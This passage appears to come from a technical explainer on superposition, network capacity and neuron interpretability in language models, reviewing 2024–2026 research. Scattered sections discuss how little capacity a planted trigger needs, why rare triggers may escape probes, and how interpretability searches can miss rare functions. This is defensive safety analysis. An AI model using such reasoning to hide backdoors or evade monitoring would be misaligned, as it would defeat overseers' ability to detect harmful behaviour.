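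Other work links attention to dense associative memories. In 2020 Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues showed that a continuous version of the exponential memory has the same update rule as attention. Krotov and colleagues have since extended this to whole transformer-like blocks, in which every step lowers a single energy function. Researchers design these "energy transformers" as memories from the start, so they aren't evidence of how an ordinary language model uses its attention heads.

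### Computing with superposed features

Weights also compute new features from existing ones. For example, a later layer may need to know whether a text is both French and about music. If each feature is either 0 or 1, one neuron can compute this:

ReLU(French + music − 1)

The AND of two features is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. A million features form about 500 billion pairs, so no layer can have a neuron for each pair.

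*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) presents a construction that needs far fewer neurons when only a few features are active at once. It connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so the neuron outputs 0 unless at least two features in its subset are active. To check whether a text is both French and about music, we average the neurons connected to both features. If both are present, each of these neurons outputs at least 1. If only French is present, a neuron can still fire by mistake when its subset contains another active feature, but in a wide enough layer such mistakes barely affect the average.

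In the theorem for superposed inputs, the number of neurons required grows roughly as √m, where m is the number of input features. (The paper's abstract gives the weaker figure of m^(2/3).) For a million features, √m is 1,000 and m^(2/3) is 10,000, but both figures leave out logarithmic factors, which are enormous at this size. Even for inputs that aren't superposed, the proof uses about (log m)^8/ε² neurons, where ε is the allowed error. With a million features and an error of 0.5, that is about 5 billion neurons. The theorems therefore show how the required number of neurons grows, but are little help in estimating how many a real layer would need.

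Hänni and colleagues also proved that in a wide enough network with random weights, a suitable dot product with the neurons' activations is enough to recover any one of these pairs. A probe may therefore detect "French and about music" after a layer that never learned anything about the combination.

### Why computing costs more than storing

The all-pairs task is unusually easy because it doesn't require selecting which pairs to compute. A trained network's weights must specify which combinations to compute and the direction in which to write each result so that later layers can use it.

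Suppose a layer has a million input features and has to compute a million chosen pairs. There are 500 billion possible pairs, so specifying one takes about 39 bits and specifying the million chosen ones takes about 39 million. More generally, specifying m chosen pairs takes a number of bits of order m log m. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the number of weights needed grows the same way. A layer with d inputs and d neurons has about d² weights in each of its matrices, so d has to grow at least as fast as √(m log m).

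A layer's width only needs to grow with log m to represent m features, as the previous section showed. The next table compares storage with computation, assuming 20 active features for storage and two weight matrices with two bits per weight for computation.

| Features | Width to represent them | Minimum width to compute as many chosen pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 3,060 | 3,100 |
| 100 million | 3,800 | 36,000 |

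Representing a million features happens to take about the same width as computing them. With 100 million features, the width needed to represent them increases by 24%, while the width needed to compute them increases more than tenfold.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first lower bounds for computation in which the inputs, neurons and outputs are all in superposition. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes their result as establishing an exponential gap between the number of features an activation vector can store and the number of computations a network of the same size can perform.

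Accurate readings require additional capacity. A probe only has to put inputs on the correct side of a threshold, so any gap between inputs with the feature and inputs without it is enough. Hänni and colleagues show that further computation requires more than this. If the gap is very small, the next layer may be unable to compute "French and about music", even though separate probes detect both features perfectly. Each reading has to be close to its correct value because the next neuron adds up the errors in its inputs and passes them on.

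In a deep network these errors would build up, so Hänni and colleagues add layers that correct them. A network of width d can then simulate a logical circuit of width about d^1.5, again ignoring logarithmic factors. For a width of 4,096, that is about 260,000 features per layer. This result applies to a hand-built network whose features are either on or off, and a trained network might do better or worse.

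### A small network that checks capitals

A network with six neurons can check whether a city is the capital of a country, for eight countries and their capitals. Each country has a different three-digit binary code, and its capital has the same code. There is one neuron for each possible digit in each position, so one neuron's group is the codes that start with 0, another's is the codes that start with 1, and so on. Each neuron counts how many of the two inputs, the country and the city, are in its group and subtracts 1, so it fires only if both are.

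Suppose France and Paris have the code 000, while Japan and Tokyo have 001. France with Paris activates three neurons, one for each digit. France with Tokyo activates only two, because the last digits differ. A threshold of 2.5 therefore accepts all the correct pairs and rejects the others. Every neuron helps recognise four capitals, so this is computation in superposition. Twelve neurons would be enough for 64 countries.

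The number of neurons grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts, but each new country and capital needs its own connections to those neurons. The facts are stored in these connections, because they contain the code.

The same task also has a solution without superposition. If France gets a score of 1 and Paris −1, Japan 2 and Tokyo −2, and so on, correct pairs add up to zero and all others don't. Two neurons, one for positive totals and one for negative, can then check any number of pairs. A six-neuron network trained on eight pairs of names used some neurons for this solution and others for superposition. So a network that handles more facts than it has neurons isn't necessarily superposing them.

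Researchers have run into this problem with other toy models. *Compressed Computation* notes that earlier toy models relied on a hidden layer smaller than the input and involved little real computation, which makes it hard to tell whether they computed in superposition or compressed the task in some other way. In its own experiments, networks trained on the all-pairs task found dense circuits instead of the sparse constructions in the proofs. *The Ball and the Box* cites a 2026 paper whose title states that compressed computation "is (probably) not computation in superposition".

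It therefore remains uncertain how much of the computation in language models happens in superposition. The proofs show that computation in superposition is possible, and the limited number of neurons is a reason to expect training to produce it.

### Bits per parameter

Researchers can measure how much trained networks store without knowing how they store it. The usual method is to train a model on random data and then use the model to compress that data. Random data has no patterns to learn, so any reduction in size beyond what its overall statistics allow must come from memorised examples. As the dataset grows, the total reduction rises until the model can store no more.

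| Study | What the model memorised | Bits per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Made-up facts | about 2 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences | about 3.6 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random sequences | 2.00 or more |

The first figure is the oldest, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) still uses it as the lower end of a range from two to four bits. The second comes from *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025), which measured GPT-style models. That paper also found that once a model is full, it memorises less about individual examples and begins to generalise.

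*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated their approach with random labels instead of whole sequences. Across networks of six widths, the most a network could memorise rose almost linearly with its number of parameters, but at less than a quarter of the earlier rate. The type of data, the architecture and the training could all contribute to the difference. The capacity of a weight is not a single constant, but all these estimates lie within a factor of five.

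These figures are also far above the 0.14 bits per counter in Kanerva's memory. That memory adds every item to its counters in the same way, whatever they already contain, whereas gradient descent can adjust all the weights together to reduce the errors that the items cause for one another.

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, small sets of extra weights that researchers train while the rest of the model stays fixed. Its figure of 2.00 bits is for an adapter on Qwen2.5-1.5B. That adapter stored the most when given the largest dataset, so it may not have reached its capacity.

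Suppose each association links a known feature to one of a million possible answers, which takes 20 bits. A model with eight billion parameters could then store about 310 million associations at 0.78 bits per parameter, 800 million at 2 bits and 1.4 billion at 3.6 bits. These estimates are generous, because the same weights also have to support grammar, reasoning and everything else the model does. But real facts often follow patterns, and a model can store a pattern once instead of storing every case.

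A rare, dangerous association would take up almost none of the capacity of a model with eight billion parameters. If the trigger is five particular tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, specifying it takes about 78 bits, and linking it to one of a million behaviours takes another 20. At 2 bits per parameter, about 50 parameters could hold these 98 bits, although training would probably spread the association over many more.

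Learning an association also takes enough exposure to it, so a model can fail to learn associations that it has room to store. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that memorising every fact in the Wikidata database would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. In the adapter experiments, several smaller models had a measured capacity of zero on the largest datasets. With training limited to 16,000 steps, the adapters learned the overall statistics of the random tokens but did not compress any sequence below the 704 bits needed to write it out.

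## Which concepts does a network drop when it runs short of room?

A network that runs short of room drops the features whose absence adds least to its training loss. The added loss depends on how often a feature occurs and how much each error on it adds, so rare features go first unless each error on them adds an unusually large amount. Experiments on toy models show this directly. In language models, the evidence comes mostly from total loss, and we can infer little from it about any particular rare concept.

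### The cost of leaving a feature out

When a network has to rebuild its input from a narrow layer, as in Elhage and colleagues' toy model, it can leave some features without a direction. Its best output for such a feature is the same constant on every input, so the average squared error is the feature's variance, however wide the layer is. A feature with a direction picks up crosstalk from the others and adds crosstalk to them. The error from crosstalk shrinks as the layer gets wider, so dropping some features lowers the total error when the layer is narrow but raises it when the layer is wide.

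To measure where the balance tips, Guo and colleagues trained networks of many widths on 10,000 features, all independent, equally common and equally important. An active feature had a random strength between 0 and 2. Each feature started with a random vector of length 1, and training could change the vector's length and direction.

In narrow layers, the features split into two groups. Some had vectors with a length of around 1, while the vectors of the others shrank to almost nothing. The features were statistically identical, so nothing about a feature itself determined its group. Even these networks represented more features than they had dimensions, so they superposed some features while dropping others. As the width increased, the dropped group became smaller and finally disappeared. Guo and colleagues call this a transition from partial to full representation.

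Take their case with 50 active features, in which each fires on 0.5% of inputs. The average squared strength of an active feature is 4/3. Leaving a feature out therefore costs

0.005 × 4/3 − 0.005² ≈ 0.0066

For wide layers, their formula for the cost of representing a feature is

(2σ²k² / md) × ln(m/k) ≈ 0.88/d

where σ², the variance of an active feature's strength, is 1/3. The two costs are equal at a width of about 130.

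The measured transition occurs at a larger width than that. Each additional feature also adds crosstalk to all the features already in the layer, which doubles the total error from adding it. Accounting for this moves the predicted transition to a width of about 265, but Guo and colleagues count their trained networks as fully representing the features only from a width of 350. The remaining gap is unsurprising, because the formulas are exact only when k is very large and m is far larger. A numerical version of the theory, which doesn't rely on those limits, predicted the measured boundary well.

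In general, the critical width is of order k log(m/k), the same as the compressed-sensing bound for nonlinear decoding. Below this width, dropped features cause most of the loss, so doubling the number of active features doubles the loss, and a little extra width hardly helps. Well above it, crosstalk causes the loss. Doubling the width then halves the loss, and doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples it.

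A network can fully represent a feature without making it reliably readable. At a width of 350, crosstalk has a standard deviation of about 0.43, while a typical active feature has a strength of 1. Reading all 10,000 features to within 0.5 would take about 5,800 dimensions by Vompa's formula from earlier, even if no strength exceeded 1. A network benefits from giving a feature a direction as soon as this lowers the average error, which can happen long before individual readings become reliable.

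### When some features are rarer than others

Guo and colleagues also trained networks on features with unequal frequencies. As the width grew, the networks represented the common features first and the rare ones last. They needed a wider layer to represent every feature than they did with equal frequencies, although the total loss was lower.

Common features also got more of the space. Guo and colleagues measured each feature's share by its effective number of dimensions, a score between 0 and 1. The scores add up to the number of dimensions in the network, so 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions have an average score of 0.1. The squared overlaps between a feature and all the others add up to roughly one divided by its score. A feature with a score of 0.05 therefore picks up about twice as much crosstalk variance as one with a score of 0.1. The networks compensated by giving rarer features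 longer vectors and more negative biases.

The feature frequencies in this experiment were only mildly unequal. The rarest feature was about a sixth as common as the most common one, whereas features in language probably differ in frequency by factors of many thousands. When Guo and colleagues made the frequencies much more unequal, vector lengths declined gradually from common to rare features, with no clear line between represented and dropped features.

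We can extend their formula to a single very rare feature, though they don't do this themselves. Leaving it out costs an amount proportional to its firing probability p. The cost of representing it is also nearly proportional to p, because a rare feature seldom adds crosstalk to anything and a more negative bias can suppress most of its false readings. The second cost divided by the first is about

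(k/2d) × ln(1/p)

With 50 active features and a width of 4,096, this is only about 0.1 for a feature that occurs once in ten million inputs. Representing that feature would be worthwhile even after accounting for the crosstalk it adds to other features. So a wide layer may have room for very rare features, although it drops them first when room runs out.

Too little training may limit rare concepts more than lack of room does. Guo and colleagues trained their networks on about 300 million inputs. With 50 features active at a time, each feature appeared about 1.5 million times, but a feature with a probability of one in ten million would have appeared about 30 times. Their results therefore apply to features that a network has had ample opportunity to learn. The networks also only copied their input through one narrow layer, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether other architectures and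 losses behave the same way.

### How importance changes the order

The loss from leaving out a feature depends on how much errors on it matter as well as how often it occurs. It is roughly the feature's importance times its frequency times its average squared strength. Leaving out a feature that occurs once in ten million inputs therefore adds as much loss as leaving out an equally strong one that occurs in 0.5% of them, if each error on the rare feature matters 50,000 times as much.

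*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) gives a general rule for how training divides the space. It defines a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension the feature gets. In the triangle from the first section, three features share two dimensions equally, so each has a capacity of 2/3. At the lowest possible loss, a little extra capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount whichever feature received it, among those that have part of a dimension. Some features are so important that they get a whole dimension and would still benefit from more, while others reduce the loss so little that they get no capacity.

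Sparsity determines how many features get part of a dimension, rather than a whole one or none. When features are sparse, the first bit of capacity given to a feature helps most and further capacity helps less, so the network does better by sharing dimensions among features. When features are dense, each addition of capacity helps more than the last, so the network gives each feature either a whole dimension or nothing.

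Scherlis and colleagues solved one model exactly, a small network that estimates a weighted sum of squared features. All the features have the same variance, and a feature's importance is its weight in the sum. When each feature is active 10% of the time, a feature gets at least part of a dimension if its importance is at least about one-eighth of the level needed for a whole dimension. That threshold falls to about one-ninetieth when each feature is active 1% of the time.

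In pre-training, a feature's importance to a language model depends on how much it improves next-token prediction, not on an explicitly assigned value. A rare trigger can therefore be worth representing if it determines a lot of text. Suppose that every training example with a certain phrase continues with the same 200-token reply. Recognising the phrase improves 200 predictions each time it occurs, while many common features improve one prediction slightly. The training loss doesn't measure harm, so a concept may matter greatly for safety and still make almost no difference to the loss.

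Something similar happens to facts stored in the weights, as Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They trained language models on ordinary web text mixed with made-up biographies, then tested whether the models could complete the facts. A model with 70 million parameters, trained on 320,000 biographies, learned almost none of them when they made up 25% of the text or less. Above about 30%, its accuracy rose steadily.

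Even when biographies make up 20% of the training text, each one accounts for less than a millionth of it. Gu and colleagues extended training at that share until every biography had come up about 3,000 times, and accuracy was still close to zero. They argue that a model with limited capacity lowers its loss more by learning web text than by learning biographies. Two results support this. Larger models learned the biographies at lower shares, and randomly removing some biographies, so that the rest came up more often, increased the total number memorised.

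### Loss and width in language models

Researchers can check the toy model's prediction in language models. If a layer represents all its features in superposition, the loss should fall in inverse proportion to the layer's width. If it represents only the most common features, the loss should depend on how common the dropped features are.

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Liu, Liu and Gore confirmed both patterns in toy models and then examined four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted the part of the loss that depends on model size to an inverse power of the width d and got an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the 1 that full representation predicts. The average squared overlap between the vectors a model uses to predict different tokens was roughly 1/d.

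The overlaps are weak evidence, because random vectors would show the same pattern. The exponent is more informative, but it has other possible explanations. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier model in which the loss falls in inverse proportion to width because many parts of the network do the same task and their errors average out. Larger models in these families also have more layers as well as greater width. As Shi and colleagues point out, the measurements concern the model's final output step and don't identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network.

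Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, tried to separate these influences with the formula

loss = a/T^(1/3) + b/d + c/(number of layers) + constant

where T measures the amount of training. It fits the published losses of DeepMind's Chinchilla models well. The fit to the Pythia models, an open family made for research, is less conclusive for width and depth because their sizes cover a limited range. Under this formula, width accounts for a third of the avoidable loss in a model with the best balance of training, width and depth. Liu and Gore acknowledge that their view is a minority one. Most explanations attribute the power laws to the data, on the assumption that models learn common or important things first and leave the rest for later.

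Even if Liu and Gore are right, a model can lack many rare features and still have a smooth loss curve. Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature, and a model has an output vector for every token whether or not it has learned to use it, but it may have none for a rarer, more abstract concept. If a model dropped 1,000 concepts that each occur once in ten million tokens, this would affect about one token in 10,000, which is too few to detect by measuring total loss against width.

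### What a narrower copy loses

Distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", offers a more direct test. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, argue that a student too narrow for all of the teacher's features has to drop the least important ones, however long it trains. They estimate the number of features that fit as

width / (p × ln(1/p))

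where p is the average firing probability. They used a sparse autoencoder to count the features in one layer of Pythia-410M, which has a width of 1,024. It gave 28,665 features with about 218 active at a time, and the formula then requires a width of 1,065 to keep them all.

Sarkar and Deka trained five students with the teacher's depth but different widths. The loss measures how far a student's predictions differ from the teacher's, in nats per token. The third column shows the part of the loss that the theory attributes to dropped features, after Sarkar and Deka scaled it to fit the measurements.

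| Student width | Features kept, by the formula | Loss from dropped features | Measured loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | 3,446 | 0.71 | 1.32 |
| 256 | 6,892 | 0.36 | 1.01 |
| 512 | 13,784 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| 768 | 20,676 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 1,024 | 27,568 | 0.00 | 0.59 |

Narrower students do worse, and the theory fits the pattern well once a constant of about 0.6 is added. But needing that constant weakens the idea that lack of room sets the floor on loss. The widest student has the same architecture as the teacher, so copying the teacher's weights exactly would bring its loss to zero. Its remaining loss of 0.59 must come from how it was trained, and imperfect training probably adds to the other students' losses too. The narrowest student also has 18 million parameters, compared with 405 million for the widest, so it has less room in its weights as well as in its activations.

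The feature count is also uncertain. It couldn't exceed the autoencoder's 32,768 latents, and Sarkar and Deka counted only latents active on more than one token in 100,000, so the calculation leaves out the rarest features.

Sarkar and Deka then trained probes for six broad concepts, including French, legal text and medical text. All six survived in the narrowest student, where the formula predicts that 88% of the teacher's features are lost. Accuracy for French was 98.9%, compared with 99.4% in the teacher. They explain that hundreds of features support each broad concept, so enough remain. They didn't test any of the fine-grained features that the formula predicts the student would lose, so that loss is still only a prediction.

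### Overlap that helps

The calculations so far treat overlap as a source of noise, which is right when features occur independently, but words and concepts don't. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues trained the same kind of toy network on real text in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026). Each feature was one of 10,000 common words, and each input recorded which of them appeared in a Wikipedia passage.

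The networks gave related words similar directions, so "December" added to the reading for "Christmas", much as in Vompa's example. In a passage that mentioned every month, the months' contributions to "Christmas" almost cancelled, which prevented a false reading. The month vectors formed a circle, like the one researchers have found in language models.

This arrangement also needs smaller weights overall. To keep 10,000 features separate enough for a ReLU to filter out the crosstalk, a network needs vectors whose squared lengths add up to about 10,000. If it exploits correlations instead, the total need only be about the width of the layer. Training that penalises large weights, as language-model training often does, therefore favours overlap between related features.

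The word "Beatles," for example, was too rare to get a nearly independent direction. In ordinary passages, the network's output still explained more than half of the variance in whether the word was present, with the help of related words. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network hardly reconstructed it. For 81% of the test passages that contained the word, the network reconstructed it better in context than alone.

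Whether a network represents a rare concept can depend on which other concepts appear with it. If a rare concept usually appears with familiar ones, the network can use those to represent it and needs little extra room. The network may then barely represent the concept when it appears in an unfamiliar setting. For a trigger planted in otherwise ordinary text, the surrounding text wouldn't help, so the network would need a separate direction or a combination of other features to identify it.

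Prieto and colleagues tested which words a decoder could recover from one of these networks, which had 800 dimensions. A linear decoder was enough for the 522 most common words, and another 4,073 needed a nonlinear one. The remaining 5,405, more than half the vocabulary, presumably fell below the threshold for either decoder and may have been missing or very poorly represented. Like the other toy networks, this one only rebuilds its input. Prieto and colleagues also have no full theory of when overlap helps and when the network filters it out.

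### Missing from the model, or missed by the search

If researchers search a layer for a rare concept and find nothing, the layer may have dropped the concept, in which case later layers can't read it from there either. Or the layer may represent the concept and the search tool may have missed it, in which case the model can still act on it. Researchers see the same result in both cases, but the implications for safety are opposite.

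If training has taught a model to respond reliably to a trigger, then recognising the trigger reduced the loss, and the model must represent it in some form, though not necessarily as a single direction. For example, a trigger made of five common words could rely on the features for those words, with a later layer detecting the combination. The concepts most likely to be absent from the model are those that made little difference to its predictions, and these are also less likely to control its behaviour.

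An absent concept can also be dangerous, because a model with no representation of a rare poison can't recognise a request for it, and no probe on the model's activations can flag one. A student model might lose such a concept even though its teacher had it, while probes for "medical text" still worked almost perfectly.

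## Do interpretable neurons show that superposition is overstated?

Several studies from 2026 found that individual neurons in language models are much easier to understand than most researchers had thought. This weakens the case for superposition among neurons, but not in the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. It also does little to rule out undetected rare concepts, because the studies mostly tested descriptions of a neuron's main function, and the same neuron may also have a rare function.

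Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts, were long the main evidence that real networks superpose features. In a 2023 Transformer Circuits Thread paper, Anthropic researchers trained a second network to split a small language model's neuron activations into more features than there were neurons, because they believed the model superposed features. If each neuron instead represents one concept, researchers could list a model's concepts by studying its neurons, without training a second network that may miss some.

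### Cats, cars and V shapes

The dispute began in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, in which he withdrew his earlier evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, co-wrote the 2020 article that popularized two examples from InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier.

The first is a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese press account of the essay, reports the new explanation that the neuron detects V shapes, including flames, the pointed faces of foxes and the jets of water from a fireboat. Round shapes push its activation the other way. The earlier researchers had used an algorithm to generate the image that activated the neuron most. The training data contained so many cats and dogs that these images picked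 up whiskers and fur that had little to do with what the neuron detects.

In the second example, a car feature feeds into a group of neurons that seemed to detect dogs. Cammarata and his co-authors took this to mean that the network stored "car" across unrelated neurons so that later layers could recover it. He now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. According to 高, the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera, which helps in recognising both cars and dogs. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit with the structure that the original interpretation requires.

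Without these examples, there is less evidence for superposition among neurons, but the reinterpretations don't show that it never happens. A label as broad as "V shape" also needs testing on images that weren't used to choose it, because a broad enough label will fit almost any set of images.

### What happens with less room

Cammarata's positive evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Researchers had originally found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. After he changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, without changing the model's size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. In smaller versions, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific kinds.

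高 describes a more extreme test, in which he cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable but broader than before. For example, one neuron for curves and loops replaced ten that had each detected curves at a different angle. If a shortage of neurons forces unrelated concepts together, it should have done so here.

The toy models in earlier sections mostly used independent features, which leave a network nothing to merge. Real concepts are related, so a network with limited capacity can represent "car" and drop the distinctions between cars. Merging a rare concept this way effectively loses it, because later layers can't identify a rare car from a neuron that responds to all cars alike.

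But ten neurons can carry more than ten features if later layers read combinations of neurons. Training a probe for each of the ten original curve angles would show whether the smaller layer had lost the angles or spread them across several neurons.

Legibility also depends on the architecture. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons explained AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, less well than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. This is compatible with Cammarata's account of older architectures, but it means that not every trained network has legible neurons.

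### One main job per pole

In many current language models, a neuron passes one dot product through a smooth version of the ReLU, then multiplies the result by a second dot product. The output can be positive or negative, and Cammarata treats each sign as a separate "pole" that may have its own job. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. A project he started at OpenAI found in 2023 that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

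He thinks much of the remaining apparent polysemanticity comes from a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron first responds to one thing and comes to respond to related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron responded to two unrelated things.

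Concepts share a neuron under superposition because they rarely occur together and so rarely interfere, whereas under recursive generalization they share it because each is close to something the neuron already detects. We can tell these explanations apart by watching neurons during training, as Cammarata did. A chain of plausible steps linking the concepts isn't enough evidence for recursive generalization, because enough steps can connect almost any two concepts. The chains need to be shorter or more consistent than those between randomly chosen concepts.

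Even a high share of single-job poles is compatible with superposition. Take the triangle from the first section, where French, music and arithmetic share two dimensions, and treat each dimension as a neuron:

| Neuron | Positive pole | Negative pole |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | French | music and arithmetic |
| Second | music | arithmetic |

In the simplest example of superposition, three of the four poles still represent only one concept each. If every pole represented one concept and all the concepts were unrelated, a layer would represent twice as many concepts as it has neurons. So whether a neuron shows superposition also depends on how its two poles are related. Two unrelated concepts on opposite poles would be in superposition, whereas "V-shaped" and "round" are opposite ends of one scale.

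Inferring superposition from neurons that respond to several concepts is also unsafe. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can do this even when the concepts' directions are at right angles, if those directions don't line up with the neurons.

### Small circuits of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how many neurons a model needs for a task. They gave Llama 3.1 8B text such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete", and measured how strongly it preferred the correct form. For each of four sentence types, they ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the top-ranked ones on 40 new pairs. The top-ranked neurons form a good circuit if the preference remains when every other neuron is fixed at its average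 and disappears when the circuit's own neurons are fixed instead.

Circuits of about 200 neurons, out of roughly 459,000 in the model, passed both tests almost perfectly. They were about as small as circuits made of sparse autoencoder latents. Much of the improvement over earlier work came from Arora and colleagues' decision to use the neurons' activations. Earlier studies had used the layer's output, after a matrix has converted those activations into a vector for the residual stream. The change made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

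The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which favors aligning features with neurons during training but not with the entries of the output vector. However, the neurons in a small circuit can do other things on other inputs. Subject–verb agreement is also a very common task. In another experiment, small sets of neurons represented intermediate steps, such as going from a city to its state, and changing their activations changed the model's answer.

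### Descriptions that predict a neuron's behaviour

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed up Cammarata's essay with tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks, or experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to zero on each forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

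If every feature were spread thinly over many neurons, removing so many activations should do more damage. But some of this sparsity comes automatically with neurons that multiply two dot products. Suppose the dot products are random and independent, and a ReLU sets negative values of the first to zero. The strongest 7.8% of activations then account for about 80% of the total squared size, even though the neurons represent no concepts.

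Tigges and colleagues also traced which earlier neurons caused each neuron to fire and which later neurons used the result. They grouped firings with similar causes and effects into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. The others had a few describable modes, though Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

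Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron. A judge model could use these descriptions to tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When a neuron was removed, simulating its strong activations token by token from its description repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired this way. The judge model could also use a description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

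The last result is especially persuasive because it requires more than finding a label that fits existing examples. The detection test is easier because random text is usually unrelated to what activates the neuron. Also, if a neuron fired in one passage in 1,000 and the judge was wrong 5% of the time, both on passages that activate the neuron and on those that don't, only about 2% of the passages it flagged in practice would be correct, rather than 95%.

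### What a neuron adds to the stream

Researchers usually interpret a neuron by looking at the inputs that activate it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also looked at its output. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream, so it can have the same effect in many contexts. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on both a question about password cracking and one about the Gospels, and makes the model more likely to output "John". The answers are John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and John, the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description based on the neuron's inputs didn't mention the name.

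Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact.

This is good evidence that neurons' outputs are interpretable, but a network can also superpose features on the input side. In the six-neuron network from an earlier section that checks capitals, each neuron responds to an arbitrary group of countries and capitals, but all six contribute to the same answer, "match". A test of outputs would show one concept per neuron, even though the network is computing in superposition.

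### How many neurons a token needs

The sparsity result of Tigges and colleagues comes from a single model, so inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, ran a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test measured how many of the strongest activations a model must keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose:

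| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers are consistent with the claim that each neuron has one main function, since a larger model may represent more about each token, with a narrower function for each neuron. But they make it much harder to explain any one prediction completely, because 286,000 short descriptions are not much easier to understand than a list of activations.

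The figure for the model that Goodfire tested also changes with the method. Tigges and colleagues removed no neurons from one expert, which processes every token. Counting that expert's neurons raises the share kept from 7.8% to about 18%. If all the active neurons are ranked together, keeping about 12% of them is enough to stay within the same loss limit.

In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router. A neuron looks selective when its strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, which is more likely if a router has already sorted the tokens. Sorting the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. Nobody has yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

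### Weak activations and unusual text

The share of neurons with one job also depends on how strong an activation must be for researchers to count it. Cammarata's example is a neuron for the Titanic that also activates, more weakly, for other voyages and steam engines. When he counts only strong activations, he estimates that closer to 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures, though his samples were relatively small. Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's influence comes from the top 3% and bottom 3% of its activations, so their evidence is strongest for those activations.

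Weak activations have a small effect on the average loss over ordinary text, but that average can't show whether they matter for something rare. Suppose that removing them raises the loss by 10 on one token in a million. The average then rises by 0.00001, whereas a 2.9% increase in an average loss of 2 is about 0.06.

The choice of text creates a similar problem. The LessWrong contributor testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that interpretability is most useful when it predicts behaviour in new situations, so descriptions need testing on text unlike the examples used to write them. The contributor suggests including gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, and "glitch tokens", which cause strange behaviour. Many of the rare functions that matter for safety would be active only on such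 text.

### A rare job in a legible neuron

In an appendix, Tigges and colleagues discuss a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare mode for tornadoes. Their method found the second mode, so it can detect at least some rare functions. But the example also shows how a description that is almost always right can omit a rare function.

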